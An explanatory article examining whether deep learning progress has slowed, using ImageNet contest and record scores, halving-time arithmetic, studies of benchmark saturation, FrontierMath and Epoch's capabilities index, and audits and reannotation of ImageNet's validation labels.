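# Is Deep Learning Progress Slowing? Evidence from Benchmarks, Real-World Images and Learning from Few Examples

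## The claim of a slowdown and how it can be tested

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It became the dominant method in artificial intelligence after 2012, when a deep learning system named AlexNet won an annual image recognition contest by a wide margin. Speech recognition, machine translation and today's chatbots also use it. Since at least 2017, some researchers and writers have argued that progress slowed after AlexNet, especially in image recognition. Others disagree, partly because "progress" can mean a better test score, a more useful product, a model that needs less data, or a new idea.

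### How a deep network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and another number, b, and applies a fixed function f to the total. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights. The weights and b are adjustable. The units form layers: an input layer that holds the raw data (for a photograph, its pixel values), an output layer with one unit for each possible answer, and hidden layers in between. A network is "deep" if it has many hidden layers. The psychologist Gary Marcus notes in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that the word does not refer to deep understanding.

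Supervised learning means training a model on examples labeled with the correct answer, such as photographs with class labels. A network that learns to recognize handwritten digits, for example, starts with random weights. Given an image of a 2, it outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. The training program then calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the output was. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so the loss is about 2.3 if the network assigned "2" a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it assigned 0.9. Back-propagation works back through the layers to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the network tends to produce the right outputs for the training images, but the real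 test is whether it also does so for images not used in training.

Image networks of AlexNet's generation also use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The network therefore does not have to learn to recognize a circle at top left separately from one at bottom right.

### ImageNet and the leap of 2012

ImageNet is a database of photographs, each labelled with the thing it shows. The 2011 data that a Stanford and Google team worked with held 16 million images in 20 thousand categories, according to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Recent progress in image recognition*. But researchers who report a score "on ImageNet" nearly always mean a smaller portion, ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million labelled training photographs (roughly 1,300 per class) and 50,000 validation photographs. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images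 for which the model's first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its first five guesses matches. This looser measure makes sense because a photograph often shows several things and the label names only one.

The contest began in 2010. Every team got at least 25% of the images wrong that year and the next, and AI Impacts notes in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* that the same would have been true in 2012 without one entry. That entry, AlexNet, got 16.4% wrong on the top-5 measure. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it with 60 million adjustable parameters and trained it on roughly a million photographs, which they also shifted, mirrored and brightened or darkened to get more examples from each.

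In 2012, error fell by about a third in a single year with the switch to deep learning. Marcus recalls that deep learning was on the front page of *The New York Times* before the year was out, and it soon became the best-known technique in the field. 2012 became the standard for judging later progress, and almost any later year looks modest by comparison. It is a slightly odd standard, though, because AI Impacts found that the drop was not equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace. AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results from which to estimate that pace.

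### The claim and who has made it

According to the strongest version of the claim, image classifiers improved very fast for a few years after 2012, and then their scores on the standard tests levelled off. Much of what they still gain on these tests does not carry over to real-world photographs, which differ from the benchmark's in angle, background and lighting. Models also still need vast numbers of examples where a person needs a few. On this view, most of the field's later successes came from more data and bigger computers, and the learning itself has hardly improved.

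People were saying the part about scores by 2017. François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the neural-network library Keras, remarked in December of that year that for vision and speech "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017", and Marcus put the remark at the head of his paper. (An earlier claimant had already backed out. Sarah Constantin, in *performance trends in ai* (2017), withdrew her statement that image recognition was slowing, on the ground that raw gains have to shrink as accuracy nears 100%.)

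Complaints about how image-recognition systems handle real photographs grew with ObjectNet, a test from MIT and IBM. Leading systems dropped 40–45% on it, according to Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* (2019). Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, took this to show that the field had spent its resources "overfitting on ImageNet", or teaching to the test. Those results came before the rise of vision-language models, which train on images paired with text and can classify images from class names alone.

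The complaint that deep learning needs too much data is at least as old. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) quotes a 2016 paper by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, who said that standard supervised deep learning had no satisfactory way to learn new concepts quickly from little data. Researchers responded with new research programmes, including one-shot, few-shot and self-supervised learning.

Marcus made the fullest early case. Deep learning, he wrote in January 2018, "may well be approaching a wall", and he listed ten limits:

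1. It is hungry for data. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can use the word at once, while a network works best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers badly. A system that played the Atari game Breakout well failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.
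3. It has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference. Programs could find an answer that a passage stated outright, and did much worse when they had to combine sentences or bring in background knowledge.
5. It is opaque, with millions of parameters that nobody can read.
6. It makes little use of prior knowledge. A network that predicts how towers of blocks fall starts with next to no physics.
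7. It does not inherently distinguish causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a stable world, which suits the board game Go better than politics or economics.
9. Its answers are often good and yet not trustworthy. Networks have taken 3D-printed turtles for rifles.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because nobody can guarantee that a system will go on working when the data change.

Marcus saw many of these as versions of one problem: networks can handle cases that fall between their training examples but do badly on cases beyond them. He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to reproduce binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks correctly reproduced even numbers, including some they had not seen in training, but failed on every odd number. They returned 14 (1110 in binary) for 15 (1111), for example, and the last digit had been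 0 in every training example.

None of the ten items on Marcus's list measures the pace of progress. They imply a slowdown only if the field is not closing these gaps, or is closing them more slowly than before. Marcus also did not want to drop deep learning, which he called one tool among many. His list describes the networks of 2017, before large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and underlie today's chatbots. A sceptical commenter in the 2026 forum thread *Invitation for bets* grants that these models have become important in coding and in certain forms of mathematical research, but still sums up 14 years of deep learning as systems that are "really good at a few specific things".

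Yarrow Bouchard takes a similar position. In late 2025 and 2026 she posted about the limits of current AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, under titles such as *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. *At least an equal level of data efficiency* (October 2025) argues that if methods that need a great deal of data and cope poorly with novelty cannot manage even driving, which people regard as routine and repetitive, they are still less likely to manage science or journalism. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (December 2025) cites Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, for the view that the age of scaling is over, so further progress has to come from fundamental research.

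Marcus wrote mainly about networks trained on labelled data, and Bouchard writes mainly about language models, so a finding about one may not apply to the other. Supervised learning on labelled images could have slowed while deep learning as a whole sped up. Both could also have advanced quickly without models learning more from each example.

### Four things "progress" can mean

The post *we have achieved noob gains in ai*, on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that much more powerful systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold and the language model GPT-3, arrived quickly, but still holds that progress has slowed. A commenter objected that this was possible only if "progress" now meant something else. The meaning had changed, and the word might now mean at least four different things.

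The simplest measure of progress is the score on a benchmark, a fixed test that everyone can run. Scores are easy to compare across years, but they can stop rising for more than one reason. Saturation means that the best models score near the ceiling and can no longer be told apart, so the test has little room left to show improvement. Stagnation means that the best models can no longer be told apart even though their scores are well below the ceiling. Label noise, meaning wrong, missing or ambiguous answers in a dataset, makes the ceiling harder to locate because a model can lose marks for a correct answer. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traced a gap between the ImageNet benchmark and the real task to the noisy process used to collect the labels.

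Hospitals and car makers care about how a model performs in use. The usual problem there is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. Nearly every model loses accuracy under such a shift, but models with better benchmark scores usually start from a higher accuracy, so researchers also measure effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on the original test set predicts. Suppose that models with 80% accuracy on the original test typically get 68% on new photographs. A model that gets 80% on the original test and 73% on the new photographs has five percentage points of effective robustness, and one that gets 80% and 68% has none. Fang et al. (2023), in *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?*, also found practical image tasks on which a higher ImageNet score did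 not consistently help.

Sample efficiency, or performance per unit of data, describes how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A model that reaches 80% accuracy from 100 photographs per class is ten times as sample-efficient, at that level, as one that needs 1,000. Few-shot learning is the extreme case, in which a model learns a new class or task from a handful of examples, often one to ten. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes "sample efficiency" as probably a crude label for a mix of different abilities, and its human examples are varied: learning to drive in a few dozen hours, working out the rule of a puzzle from a couple of cases, and settling into a new job.

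Estimates of sample efficiency also depend on which data is counted. Most current models go through pretraining, a general round of training on a large dataset, before they are adapted to particular tasks. Many language models can then do in-context learning, which means doing a new task from examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. A model that picks up a task from five such examples may already have been trained on trillions of words. Sample efficiency seems to have advanced greatly if only the five examples are counted, but it may have hardly improved if the pretraining data is included. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel includes it in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years and thinks that models improved mainly because companies trained them on more and better data. He adds that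 this may still make business sense, since a company pays for the training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

The rate of new ideas is the hardest of the four to measure, and AlexNet shows that it can differ greatly from the others. Scores rose sharply in 2012, yet the network's design and training algorithm would have looked very familiar to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, in 1989. *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, a post on the Progress Forum, credits the improvement to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and who built the web services that helped to collect and label the photographs.

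### What the evidence can bear on

Yearly ImageNet results, taken alone, are evidence only about benchmark scores. Audits of ImageNet's labels help distinguish saturation of the benchmark from stagnation in the models, because they show how much of the remaining error comes from the models and how much from incorrect labels. Tests on newly collected photographs show whether a better score holds up on different images, but not whether it improves anyone's work. Evidence about performance in use has to come from practical tasks, such as sorting pictures from wildlife cameras, and from systems in service.

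Studies that separate the gains from new methods, computing power and careful tuning come closest to measuring the rate of new ideas. Curves showing how error falls as training sets grow, few-shot tests, and comparisons with human learners all provide evidence about performance per unit of data. Surveys of experts and records of past forecasts show what informed people expected, but don't directly measure any of the four. A claim of a slowdown that dates back to 2017 is old enough to check against what has happened since.

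## Benchmark scores over time

### The ImageNet record

The ImageNet contest ran its classification task every year from 2010 to 2017. Teams trained on the same photographs, and the organizers scored them on photographs outside the training set. The winners' errors up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues. The last two errors come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The two right-hand columns are calculated from these errors.

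| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America and partners | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 1.3 (two years) | 37% (two years) |

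Measured in percentage points, error fell the most in 2012, by a wide margin, and the gains shrank from 2015 on. As a share of the remaining error, the reductions in 2014 and 2015 were both larger than the one in 2012. The last two years of the contest brought small gains in percentage points, but together they removed about the same share of the error as AlexNet had removed in one year. The number of teams had also grown. Russakovsky and colleagues counted 24 in 2013, more than in the three previous years combined, and 36 in 2014.

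For comparison, a person who had studied the classes and then labelled 1,500 of the test photographs got 5.1% wrong. This was the better of two people's scores, so it is only a rough guide to human performance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) also describes an informal trial in which five untrained people got between 11% and 26% wrong. ResNet made fewer errors than the trained person in 2015, and the organizers dropped the classification task after 2017.

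Researchers went on using ImageNet, but the later records are for top-1 accuracy, usually on the 50,000 validation photographs.

| Date | System | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet (public copy) | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| 2022 | Model by Yu and colleagues | 91.0% | 9.0% |
| February 2023 | BASIC-L, trained with Lion | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| November 2023 | OmniVec | 92.4% | 7.6% |

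The AlexNet figure comes from *MAPS* (2026), which lists trained networks that anyone can download. *StableTTA* (2026) reports that the downloadable copy gets 20.9% wrong on the top-5 measure, while the contest entry got 16.4%, so the figure slightly understates the original's performance. The next two results come from Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Their optimizer, Lion, is a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training, which they found by having a computer search through possible rules. The last row comes from Srivastava and Sharma (2023), in *OmniVec*, who trained one network on images, video, audio, text and 3D data and then tuned it on ImageNet's training photographs.

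### Why accuracy has to flatten

Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit, however well the research is going. A classifier whose error starts at 40% and halves every year would go from 60% accuracy to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. Its yearly gain would drop from 20 points to 2.5, even though its error halves each time.

Taking the negative logarithm of the error removes this effect. For the same classifier, −ln(error) goes from 0.92 to 1.61, 2.30, 3.00 and 3.69. It rises by about 0.69 a year, so its graph is a straight line.

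Sarah Constantin claimed that progress had slowed, but later withdrew the claim. Her graph of raw ImageNet accuracy had shown a jump in 2012 and then levelled off, but when she plotted the negative log of the error instead, the line for 2010–2016 was roughly straight apart from the 2012 jump. She then plotted results for six image-recognition datasets the same way, using a crowdsourced collection. All of them showed steady improvement, except possibly MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits on which the best error was already about 0.2%.

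The contest results support Constantin, at least up to 2015. On the log scale the winners gained 0.45 in 2012, 0.34 in 2013, 0.56 in 2014 and 0.63 in 2015, so progress was faster in the third year after AlexNet than in AlexNet's own year. From 2015 to 2017 they gained only 0.23 a year. Chollet saw diminishing returns in this period, and the log scale gives him some support, although Constantin's correction might seem to refute him. But the slower rate comes from a single comparison between two contests. The log scale is also biased, because it has no lower limit on error, whereas wrong labels would leave even a perfect classifier with some errors.

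### How long the error took to halve

The same information is easier to compare as halving times. If the error falls from E₀ to E₁ in t years, the average halving time is t divided by log₂(E₀/E₁).

From 2012 to 2017, the contest's top-5 error fell from 16.4% to 2.25%, a factor of 7.3, so it halved about every 1.7 years. From 2012 to 2022, top-1 error fell from 43.5% to 9.0%, a factor of 4.8, so it halved every 4.4 years.

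The difference between these figures overstates any slowdown, because one uses top-5 error and the other top-1, and top-5 error falls faster. *StableTTA* lists both measures for the same networks. Between AlexNet and ConvNeXt-Large, a much newer network, top-5 error fell from 20.9% to 3.0% (2.8 halvings), while top-1 error fell from 43.5% to 15.6% (1.5 halvings). Each halving of top-1 error therefore corresponds to nearly two halvings of top-5 error.

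At that ratio, the 2.9 halvings of the contest years correspond to about 1.5 halvings of top-1 error. Top-1 error halved 2.3 times over the whole decade, which leaves about 0.8 halvings for 2017–2022. By this rough estimate, image classifiers kept improving after the contest ended, but at about half the earlier pace. AI Impacts also judged in 2020 that scores were still rising, though more slowly than before.

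The models that set the later records also trained on a lot of data outside ImageNet. Progress looks slower still in strictly supervised learning, where networks train only on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and the case for a slowdown is strongest there. *ViT-5* (2026) describes one such network that reached 86.0% accuracy, while the best earlier networks in its comparison reached 85.4% and 85.5%. Error fell from AlexNet's 43.5% to 14.0% in about 14 years, which is 1.6 halvings, or one every eight or nine years.

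### The near halt after 2022

The record has hardly moved since 2022. The 91.1% score of February 2023 beat the previous best by 0.1 points, or 50 photographs out of 50,000. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, because the standard error of each score (the typical error from testing on a limited sample) is about 0.13 points.

OmniVec's 92.4% is a bigger improvement, removing about 15% of the remaining error, but the figure comes from the company itself. If it is still the record for networks tuned on ImageNet in the usual way, the error has fallen by about 16% in four years, a rate at which halving it would take about 16 years. The average halving time since 2012 then rises from 4.4 years to 5.6, or to 6.1 without OmniVec's result.

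The models may have improved more than this record suggests. Chen and colleagues also ran a zero-shot test, in which a vision-language model classifies ImageNet photographs without having trained on ImageNet's labels. They raised the zero-shot record from 86.3% to 88.3%, a gain of 2 points, compared with 0.1 points on the ordinary test. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if scores on the ordinary test were near their ceiling, although zero-shot classification was also newer and probably had more easy gains left.

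Researchers still use ImageNet, which *ViT-5* calls the most widely used benchmark for comparing the basic designs of vision networks. But many recent papers test under special conditions, so their results aren't directly comparable with the standard scores. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims a record of 89.3% for linear probing, which means freezing a trained network and fitting only a simple final layer to the ImageNet labels. This is harder than tuning the whole network, so 89.3% does not represent a decline from 92.4%.

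*StableTTA*, by contrast, reports about 96% for several networks, well above every figure in the table. Its method changes how a trained network makes predictions at test time, without any new training. It also raises the score of AlexNet, a network from 2012, from 56.5% to 89.3%. Such a large gain for an old network suggests that much of the improvement comes from the changed test procedure, so the 96% is hard to compare with scores obtained without it.

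### Other benchmarks

ImageNet is a single, unusually long-lived benchmark. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) compiles results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public website where researchers logged scores. An earlier version of the paper, which covered 1,688 benchmarks, is still often quoted.

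To see how records develop, they took every benchmark measure with at least five successive records spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 and had a program group the curves by shape. It found three groups:

- 460 curves (43%) rose more or less continuously.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off.
- 241 (22%) stayed flat for a while and then shot up.

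Ott and colleagues give ImageNet as their example of continuous growth, which counts against using it as the standard example of a plateau. However, their data end in mid-2022, just before growth in the record score slowed to its recent pace.

About a third of the curves in the final version show stagnation or saturation, whereas The Decoder, reporting on the earlier version, wrote that a majority of benchmarks quickly reach that point. The sample is also patchy. The researchers estimate that the website held only about a third of all record-setting results, and nearly half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time.

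Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons why a curve levels off: the technology may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest in the test, or scores may have reached the highest level the test allows. Only the first is a slowdown in the technology, and a reader cannot distinguish it from the other two by the shape of the curve. The rescaling makes this harder, because every curve ends at 1 whether the best model scored 98% or 40%.

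Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure saturation directly. They used an index to assess whether the top five models on each of 60 language-model benchmarks still scored far enough apart to be ranked.

1. Take the score s₁ of the best model and the score s₅ of the fifth best, as fractions between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate the uncertainty of each score. The standard error of a score s is √(s(1 − s)/m), where m is the "effective" number of test questions. They set m to the square root of the real number, n.
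3. Combine the two. The standard error of the gap is √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m).
4. Divide the gap s₁ − s₅ by this standard error to get R.
5. The saturation index is S = exp(−R²). It is 1 if the first and fifth models have the same score, and it sinks towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty.

Saturation counts as high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when S is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 in the very high group. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated: 54.5% of those more than five years old were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the last two years, though this difference was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference.

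The choice of m can move ImageNet from one end of the saturation scale to the other. Suppose the best model scores 91.3% and the fifth best 90.5% (invented but realistic figures). ImageNet has 50,000 validation photographs, and the square root of 50,000 is about 224. With m = 224, the standard error of the gap is 2.7 points, so the gap of 0.8 points gives R = 0.29 and S = 0.92, and ImageNet would be very highly saturated. With m = 50,000, the standard error is 0.18 points, R is 4.4 and S is practically zero.

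The second calculation is the ordinary statistical one. A gap of 0.8 points is 400 photographs, far more than chance would normally produce. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately shrink the number of questions because the benchmarks in their collection range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost automatically. The motive is reasonable, but S = 0.92 therefore does not show that the models are statistically tied in the usual sense.

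They tested how much the choice affects their own results. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category out of five. So the index is fairly good at showing which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the headline figure of 29 out of 60 is less reliable.

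The second difficulty, which matters more for the question of a slowdown, is that the index can be high both when models have mastered a task and when they have stopped improving without mastering it. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, but their formula has no term for the highest achievable score and uses the best score so far instead. If the two ImageNet models had scored 41.3% and 40.5%, S would have been 0.97, higher than for their actual scores, even though the test would have been far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

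Either way, 42.9% of the benchmarks from the last two years were already saturated by this measure. If that were mainly because models were getting stuck, we would expect many new tests to have low scores that don't rise. On some recent, very hard tests, scores have risen.

### Newer tests and a combined index

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

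By the halving arithmetic above, the FrontierMath error halved more than five times in 14 months, compared with once every 21 months in ImageNet's best years. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress on FrontierMath. Epoch had corrected the test in between, after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so a single problem is worth more than two points. Test-makers also choose such problems because current models fail on them, so scores start near zero, and once models can solve any of the problems, they can often soon solve most of them. Still, a rise from 5% to nearly 100% is hard to reconcile with a general standstill.

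Models get close to the maximum score on single tests too quickly for those tests to show a long trend, so Epoch combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can keep rising after models reach the top of any one test, as long as harder tests replace it. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). It rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by 24.7 in the next 21.

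Epoch's analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The analysis used data up to the end of 2025, and the pace has been similar since. A point on this index has no natural meaning, just as a point of accuracy means different things at 60% and at 95%, so the 90% figure depends on how Epoch built the scale. The index covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can count as evidence against the claim that deep learning as a whole has slowed, but it doesn't measure how fast networks improve when they have only a fixed set of labelled photographs to learn from.

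No record of best scores shows whether a gain came from a better idea, a larger computer, more data or a hundred extra attempts at tuning. Such records also omit models that only match the best score, even if they do so with a tenth of the data, and everything the test doesn't measure. *State-of-the-Art*, a 2025 paper on the culture of benchmarking, gives the example of GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks whose makers combined the scores in a plain average, as if all nine tasks mattered equally.

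The same paper notes that small, regular gains on one number look like steady progress and encourage people to extrapolate. Past records give little reason to trust such extrapolation, whether it predicts continued progress or a continued plateau. More than a fifth of the curves that Ott and colleagues grouped were flat before they rose sharply, so anyone who declared during the flat years that progress had stopped would have been wrong about every one of those.

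## Audits of ImageNet's labels

The best ImageNet score has stayed between 91% and 92.4% since 2022, and faulty labels in the test may be part of the reason.

The makers of ImageNet searched the internet for pictures of each class, such as "quill", and then asked people whether each picture showed that class. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems with the resulting labels. Many pictures show several things but have only one label. Some labels are wrong but look right until a person sees the alternatives. For example, one picture labelled "quill" shows a feather boa, which is also an ImageNet class. And a few classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

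### The audits of 2020 to 2022

Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the validation photographs. They used the predictions of six networks as suggestions and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. Five crowd workers judged the suggested labels for each of the remaining 24,889 photographs. A photograph could now have several correct labels, and a prediction counted as right if it matched any of them.

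ImageNet's original labels were right 90.0% of the time when measured against the new labels. Two networks, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored 90.5%, so their predictions matched people's judgements slightly better than the original labels did.

Progress also looked slower on the new labels, especially among the stronger networks. For each point gained on the original labels, the weaker half of the networks gained 0.86 points on the new ones, and the stronger half gained 0.51. The usual slowdown as scores approach 100% does not fully explain this, because the later networks also removed a smaller share of the remaining error on the new labels than on the original ones. Between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a network in the middle of the list that Beyer and colleagues give, error fell by 52% on the original labels and 60% on the new ones. Between ResNeXt-101 and Noisy Student, it fell by 44% on the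 original labels and 36% on the new ones (calculated from the scores in the same list).

One reason is that the stronger networks had learned patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. More than three quarters of the photographs that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues concluded in the same year that it had become hard to tell whether further gains on ImageNet were meaningful or only reflected the benchmark's quirks.

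The audits also changed the comparison with people. ResNet had beaten a trained person in 2015 on top-5 error, which allows five guesses per photograph, so a network that detects a turtle can name all five of ImageNet's turtle classes. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) allowed one guess and accepted any correct label. Three of the researchers first reviewed 182,597 predictions by 72 networks to decide which labels were correct. Five of them then studied the classes and labelled 1,000 validation photographs. They scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, compared with 84.2% for ResNet-50 and 95.5% for the best network of 2020. By this measure, networks only drew level with the best person around 2020. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99% and the best network 95%. The test slightly favoured the people, since three of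 the five had seen the photographs while reviewing the labels, though at least six months earlier.

Two years later, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked by hand all 676 apparent mistakes that a large network, ViT-3B, had made on 20,000 of the photographs. In 298 cases (44%), the prediction was correct or arguable, or the original label was faulty. The paper's title, *When does dough become a bagel?*, comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that the network had classified as a bagel. The network had also classified a yellow car without a taxi sign as a taxi. The reviewers worked out the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the prediction was right.

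After these corrections, ViT-3B scored 97.9%, and a second network, Greedy Soups, scored 98.6%. The best of Shankar's five people scored 97.4% on the corrected labels but was still slightly ahead on objects, with 99.0% against 98.8% for Greedy Soups. But about 40% of ViT-3B's remaining errors were "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. For example, it mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

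Vasudevan and colleagues also found that 797 validation photographs have exact copies in the training set, each under a different label, so a network that had memorized its training data perfectly would get all of them wrong.

This kind of audit examines only the photographs on which a network disagrees with the label, so it misses those where both are wrong in the same way. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gives some idea of how many errors could be missed. Experts reviewed validation photographs that a program had flagged as suspicious and others that it had not. They found faults in 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. In more than half of the faulty unflagged cases, the label was correct but a second one was too, so about 7% of the unflagged labels were wrong.

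### The 2026 reannotation

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs from scratch. They worked as follows:

1. They trained seven annotators and sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that nobody had to keep all of them in mind.
2. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied its photographs and wrote a definition of each class based on what they showed. The class "ear, spike, capitulum", for example, officially means a spike of grain, but most of its pictures show corn.
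3. The annotator then drew a box around each object from any ImageNet class that stood out at first glance, and labelled it. Software suggested boxes and labels, which the annotator could ignore. For difficult species, annotators consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs.
4. The researchers gave some photographs to several annotators to check that they agreed, and revised the guidelines whenever a new kind of problem came up.
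5. Annotators then began a second pass through the photographs with the finished guidelines. This time the suggestions came from multimodal language models, which are chatbot models that accept images as well as text. The second pass was still going on when the paper came out, but Volkov and colleagues expected only minor changes.

The researchers first asked annotators to label every visible object, however small, but dropped this instruction because the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked.

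| | One valid label | Several valid labels | No valid label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label valid | 28,685 | 15,279 | – | 43,964 |
| Original label wrong | 2,763 | 1,387 | 1,886 | 6,036 |
| Total | 31,448 | 16,666 | 1,886 | 50,000 |

About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 classes.

Volkov and colleagues then tested ten models on the 48,114 photographs with at least one valid label. The table shows four of the models. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 are supervised networks tuned on ImageNet's labels, SigLIP2-g is a vision-language model, and GPT-5.4 is a multimodal language model from OpenAI. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the published scores.

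| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, where the original is valid | New labels, where the original is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 96.8% | 33.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | 95.8% | 34.8% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | 93.6% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | 80.8% | 44.1% |

The models that depend least on ImageNet's labels gained the most from the correction. GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, whereas EVA-02 gained almost nothing. On photographs whose original label was wrong, the order of the four models is reversed, and GPT-5.4 comes first. But all four score badly on these photographs, which are probably hard to classify as well as mislabelled.

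### A ceiling at about 91%

These counts allow an estimate of the highest score that an honest classifier could get on the original labels. Suppose that a classifier always names something that really is in the picture. Of the 48,114 photographs, 4,150 have a wrong original label, and on those it would be marked wrong every time. Its score would be at most (48,114 − 4,150) / 48,114, or about 91.4%. EVA-02 scored 91.33%. (The ceiling is arithmetic from the counts, not a figure that Volkov and colleagues give.)

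The record scores in the previous section cover all 50,000 photographs, including the 1,886 that have no right answer. Even if the classifier got credit for all of those, it would reach only 91.7%, below OmniVec's 92.4%. If OmniVec's score comes from the same 50,000 photographs and the new labels are correct, OmniVec must have matched at least 350 wrong labels.

Photographs with several valid labels lower the ceiling further. If a picture shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard, and the original label is "desk", a classifier that answers "monitor" is right but gets no credit. A classifier that chose at random among each photograph's valid labels would score about 72%. This figure underestimates the ceiling, because the original label often names the most prominent object, which a good classifier would also tend to choose. The real ceiling is probably between 72% and 91.4%.

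EVA-02 came within a tenth of a point of the upper figure even though it also made real mistakes on correctly labelled photographs. It can only have made up for those mistakes by matching wrong labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, used new labels for 625 of the classes, in which annotators had replaced the original label on 2,972 photographs. Calculations from the published scores show that EVA-02 gave the rejected original label on about 61% of these photographs, and OpenAI's older model GPT-4o on about 38%.

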